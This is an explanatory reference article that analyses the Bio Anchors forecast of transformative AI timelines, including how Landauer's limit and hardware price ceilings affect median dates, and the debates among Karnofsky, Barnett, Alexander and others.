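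The evidence from the latest generation is mixed. According to Sharma, the R200 is no more energy-efficient than its predecessor, the B200, because its power draw rose from about 1 kilowatt to around 2. Nvidia's claimed gains come from faster memory and better connections between chips. However, Sharma's 4-bit figure for the B200 may be too high. His table shows the chip's efficiency rising fivefold from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, but he writes elsewhere that halving the precision brings a two- to fourfold gain. If each halving only doubled the B200's efficiency, the R200 would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the B200.

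Saving energy can also make hardware more expensive. Transistors switch more slowly at low voltages, and adiabatic circuits save energy by switching gradually, so a developer would need more chips to finish a training run on time. With the cost of chip factories already rising, the cheapest design would probably use well over the minimum possible energy.

### Landauer's limit in estimates of brains and evolution

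Landauer's limit also appears in the Bio Anchors estimates of how much computation a transformative model needs, where it limits how much a brain could have computed. Assuming that brains reach the limit overstates the training requirement and makes the forecast too late, while assuming that hardware will reach it understates the price of computation and makes the forecast too early.

Joseph Carlsmith used the limit this way in his Open Philanthropy report on the brain's computing power, which Cotra drew on. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP takes at least one erasure, a computer performing 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second should be able to match the brain. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, but he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.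 He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

Wolpert accepts the calculation as a rough upper bound and expects it to be a large overestimate, because neurons use complicated machinery to send a single bit. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware should have about that much room to improve. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. That is about six orders of magnitude below Forethought's figure, and only about twice the R200's peak operations per joule for much simpler 4-bit operations.

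Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS study, applied the limit to the whole of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^47 erasures at 3 kelvin, the temperature of space. Erdil takes off two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, two or three because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, four or five because real systems fall short of the limit, and two or three because most of the energy did not go into evolution. He arrives at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's evolution anchor.

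Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body and get upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's 10^41. After deductions for temperature, erasures and inefficiency, Erdil's conversion rate is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, almost the same as for a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second. The change of method therefore probably explains less of the gap than other assumptions do, such as how much of the sunlight reaching Earth is used for computation.

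## What the ceiling does to the forecast dates

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar delays Cotra's median date by about one day. In 2052, the median year, her curve is at 7 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar, about three orders of magnitude below the ceiling, and doubling without a ceiling would give a figure only 0.07% higher. The difference is large by 2100, when doubling without a ceiling would give 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP per dollar, 2.6 orders of magnitude above the ceiling.

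The dates in the two tables below are this reference's own calculations from Cotra's inputs. Spending at her cap of 1% of GDP is about $540 billion in 2052 and $2.2 trillion in 2100. The largest run in 2052 could therefore use about 4 × 10^32 FLOP. The calculations assume that the probability reaches 50% at that amount. They ignore algorithmic gains after 2052, so the later dates may be a few years too late.

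| Ceiling (FLOP per dollar) | 50% probability | Largest run in 2100 (FLOP) | Long-horizon median affordable | Evolution median affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | About 2100 or later | 2 × 10^32 | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |
| 10^22 | 2052, three months later | 2 × 10^34 | 2074 | Not by 2100 |
| 10^24 | 2052 | 2 × 10^36 | 2063 | 2082 |
| None | 2052 | 10^39 | 2063 | 2078 |

The last two columns include the largest algorithmic gains Cotra allows, which are four orders of magnitude for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor.

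A ceiling has to be very low to change the median. With a ceiling of 10^20 operations per dollar, a developer in 2100 could afford only about as much computation as Cotra expects in 2050, when her probability of transformative AI is a little under 50%. The five chip improvements she could foresee would reach only 1.4 × 10^19, so her median depends on progress beyond them. But it requires only about fifty times more computation per dollar than they would provide, which is within the CMOS limit of roughly 4 × 10^22 for 8-bit arithmetic.

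The evolution anchor is much more sensitive to the ceiling. In 2100, a training run of 2 × 10^36 FLOP with five orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain is equivalent to 2 × 10^41 FLOP, only twice the anchor's median of 10^41. By then FLOP per dollar, spending and algorithmic progress are all at or near limits that Cotra chose by judgment, and lowering any one of those limits by a factor of three would put the median out of reach. If Erdil's estimate of 10^45 FLOP for evolution is right, that amount is out of reach in 2100 even with no ceiling on FLOP per dollar.

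### The halving time matters more for the median

| Price halving time | Ceiling | 50% probability | Affordable in 2100, as a multiple of the evolution median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 years | 10^24 | 2048 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 years | 10^24 | 2052 | 2.2 |
| 2.95 years | 10^24 | 2056 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 years | 10^24 | 2061 | 1.2 |
| 4.1 years | 10^24 | 2067 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 years | 10^21 | 2055 | 0.002 |
| 3.5 years | 10^21 | 2064 | 0.002 |

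Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs typically used in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. That difference alone moves the median forecast date by eight years. Lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 to 3.5 years delays the median by nine years, while lowering the ceiling a thousandfold, to 10^21, delays it by three.

For 2100, however, the lower ceiling has the larger effect. It cuts the computation a developer can afford by a factor of 1,000, while the slower rate roughly halves it, because computing power per dollar still has time to get close to the ceiling.

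### Karnofsky's claims about 2060 and 2100

In his 2021 summary of Bio Anchors, Karnofsky wrote that even the evolution anchor, which he considers very conservative, gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. He also wrote that by then the world would probably go from having too little computation to run a human-sized model at all to having "extremely plentiful compute". He said this second claim depended on somewhat fewer estimates and assumptions.

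The claim about evolution follows from Cotra's inputs, but only narrowly. It would still hold if the halving time were 3.5 years, but not if the ceiling were 10^22, because a developer in 2100 could then afford only about a fiftieth of the evolution anchor's median. "Extremely plentiful" is easier to justify if the standard is the medium-horizon anchor, whose median is affordable by about 2050 under every ceiling in the first table.

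Karnofsky also reports that Cotra expected her forecast to be too aggressive over the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out, which is when the ceiling has its effect. She therefore thought something would probably make up for the ceiling, whether better hardware or a cheaper way to build transformative AI.

A few months later, in November 2021, Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, put much less weight on the details. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. Developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, he wrote, and computation probably isn't the only obstacle. He contrasted the method with climate models, which try to include every major factor that affects temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he used it to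 judge which probabilities were reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

He would be "mildly surprised" if 2060 passed without transformative AI. On most topics he would turn that into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. His main reason was that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute". He added that researchers would have had 40 years to improve algorithms and collect training data.

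These probabilities are much less sensitive to the hardware forecast than the claim about evolution is. The ceiling reduces FLOP per dollar in 2060 by less than 1%. If the cost of computing halved every 3.5 years, FLOP per dollar in 2060 would be sixteen times lower, but the model would still reach 50% in 2061. Even with a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per dollar, the model gives a probability of around 50% for 2100, well inside Karnofsky's range.

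### The exchange with Barnett

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett quoted the "extremely plentiful" passage as an example of a mistaken conclusion. He thought the model reached such large amounts of computation mainly because Cotra assumed prices would fall faster than they had over the previous decade. He noted that under the conservative assumptions in her own sensitivity analysis, developers do not get very close to being able to re-run evolution by 2100.

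The argument continued in March 2022, after Karnofsky sent a short summary of his views to the economist Tyler Cowen. Karnofsky had written that the analysis could be run in many ways, but "they all point to transformative AI this century". Barnett replied on Twitter that he broadly agreed but found the claim misleading, because the result depended on decades of fast progress in hardware and algorithms.

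Karnofsky replied on 31 March in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a page on Cold Takes. He conceded that his wording had been unclear and said he had meant that the report tried many approaches. He also accepted that someone could use the framework to reach a later date. But he said that Barnett had not proposed an alternative path for hardware or worked out how it would change the forecast. This criticism is only partly fair, because Barnett had given a halving time of three to four years, though he had not given any resulting dates.

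Karnofsky's main evidence was Cotra's conservative analysis, which uses a halving time of 3.5 years, a ceiling only four orders of magnitude above the level at the time, and several other cautious assumptions. The weighted average still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and only the evolution anchor gives a lower chance. He thought the low ceiling probably mattered more than the slower halving time.

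Karnofsky is right about that for 2100, but the reverse is true for the median. A ceiling four orders of magnitude above the 2020 figure is 10^21, and in the second table this ceiling and the slower rate together move the median only to 2064. The other cautious assumptions must account for most of the remaining delay to 2100. This supports his broader point that a date after 2100 takes "a lot of" conservative assumptions at once. On the evolution anchor, he concedes Barnett's criticism.

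In the comments under his original post, Barnett replied that a conservative median of exactly 2100 made Karnofsky's statement to Cowen correct "by the slimmest of margins". Readers would probably have taken Karnofsky's statement to mean that even the conservative case gave a date well before 2100.

They also disagreed about what would happen if hardware progress slowed. Karnofsky expected companies to put more effort into software and specialised chips, so he objected to lowering the hardware forecast without changing the other inputs. Barnett agreed with that objection, but he did not expect algorithms to improve faster. Companies would have more reason to look for better algorithms, but researchers would gain less computing power to test them on, which he considered one of the main bottlenecks.

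Another commenter in the same thread argued that trends in computation are weaker evidence than they look. The commenter wrote that people in 1950 extrapolated energy consumption in much the same way, and it "failed quite badly". The commenter thought the evidence for transformative AI before 2100 should multiply the prior odds by about two, while others seemed to be multiplying them by about six. On Twitter, Barnett had cited an Open Philanthropy report that put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at around 20%, without relying on a model like Cotra's. If the prior is 20%, multiplying the odds by six gives 60%, and multiplying them by two gives 33%, the bottom of Karnofsky's range.

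### Whether the model only restates Moore's law

According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist made a broader objection, that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If Moore's law does continue, developers will eventually have enough computation for almost any method, even simulating evolution.

Cotra's results depend heavily on falling prices. If FLOP per dollar stayed at its 2025 level, the largest run in 2100 would use about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Even with the full algorithmic gains, that would cover the medians of only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25%. But the median forecast date requires about 11 doublings of FLOP per dollar after 2025, and the ceiling prevents the curve from going much beyond 21, so the forecast doesn't assume that prices fall indefinitely.

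Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. The meteor comparison is too generous to the forecast, because hardly anyone expects a meteor to hit this century, while many people expect chip progress to slow. He argued more convincingly that a price forecast cannot produce a date without an estimate of how much computation is needed, and that estimate was the part Cotra had worked on most.

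Alexander tested the model in his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten. He set the halving time to 3.5 years, cut the spending cap from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered GDP growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with a halving every 1.5 years, dropped the genome anchor, and weighted the other anchors equally. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Under the long-horizon anchor, transformative AI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and under the evolution anchor it would probably not arrive this century. He changed several inputs at once, some pushing the date later and others earlier, so the small shift in the median does not show that each input is unimportant.

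### The forecasting tournament's inputs

Hadshar ran a similar test with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. She kept Cotra's training requirements and her ceiling of 10^24, and replaced several other inputs with figures inferred from the superforecasters' median answers:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 (2022 update) | 7 × 10^17 |
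| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run around 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of training requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 20% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 and 60% by 2100, with a median of about 2090. Using the most aggressive end of their forecasts, Hadshar got a median of about 2065, and using the most conservative end, a median after 2100.

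The 4.1-year halving time alone would move Cotra's original median only to 2067. Hadshar found that slower growth in spending was the biggest single cause of this delay. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest run in 2100 would cost about $17 billion, less than a hundredth of what Cotra's forecast allows. The ceiling hardly matters in this version, because FLOP per dollar in 2090 would still be less than a tenth of it.

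The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of what the most expensive training run had cost was already above their median forecast for 2024. The 2090 date is therefore a poor guide to when transformative AI will become affordable, although it shows how much the model depends on spending.

The superforecasters themselves were more sceptical than the 2090 date implies. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs. Most of their scepticism must have come from doubts about the model or its training requirements, or from the survey's strict definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

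### What the forecast got wrong

Data since 2020 suggest that the largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of John Crox's 2025 comparison, the early forecasts were fairly close on FLOP per dollar and spending. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and efficiency actually rose about 200% a year, which means it tripled. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because companies trained models for longer, which the forecasts had ignored. Together, better algorithms and larger runs increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasts had expected 3.6-fold.

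Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Removing the ceiling would not make a similar difference until 2100, when the factor would be 430.

Alexander traces the mistake to Cotra's reliance on the 2020 study of image classifiers. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and is slower on easy tasks where researchers have already found the simple improvements. The study measured progress on one such task, matching AlexNet. Cotra had also adjusted the study's rate downwards, which made the error larger. Nostalgebraist had criticised this part of the forecast too, almost as an aside, and Alexander concludes that it was the part that mattered most.

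Crox entered the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, which also models AI speeding up its own development. The median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's original model gives the same year. Her 4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, adjusted for algorithms getting three times better each year since 2020, reaches the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 in 2030 if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

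That result ignores Cotra's separate limit on algorithmic gains. Reaching the requirement in 2030 takes a gain of about 80,000-fold, and she allows only 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would already have reached that limit in 2026. If the limit were real, developers would then have to rely on hardware and spending. With the computation in the largest runs still growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach the requirement in about 2034. The limit on algorithms can therefore delay this anchor's date by three or four years, while the ceiling on FLOP per dollar has almost no effect on it.
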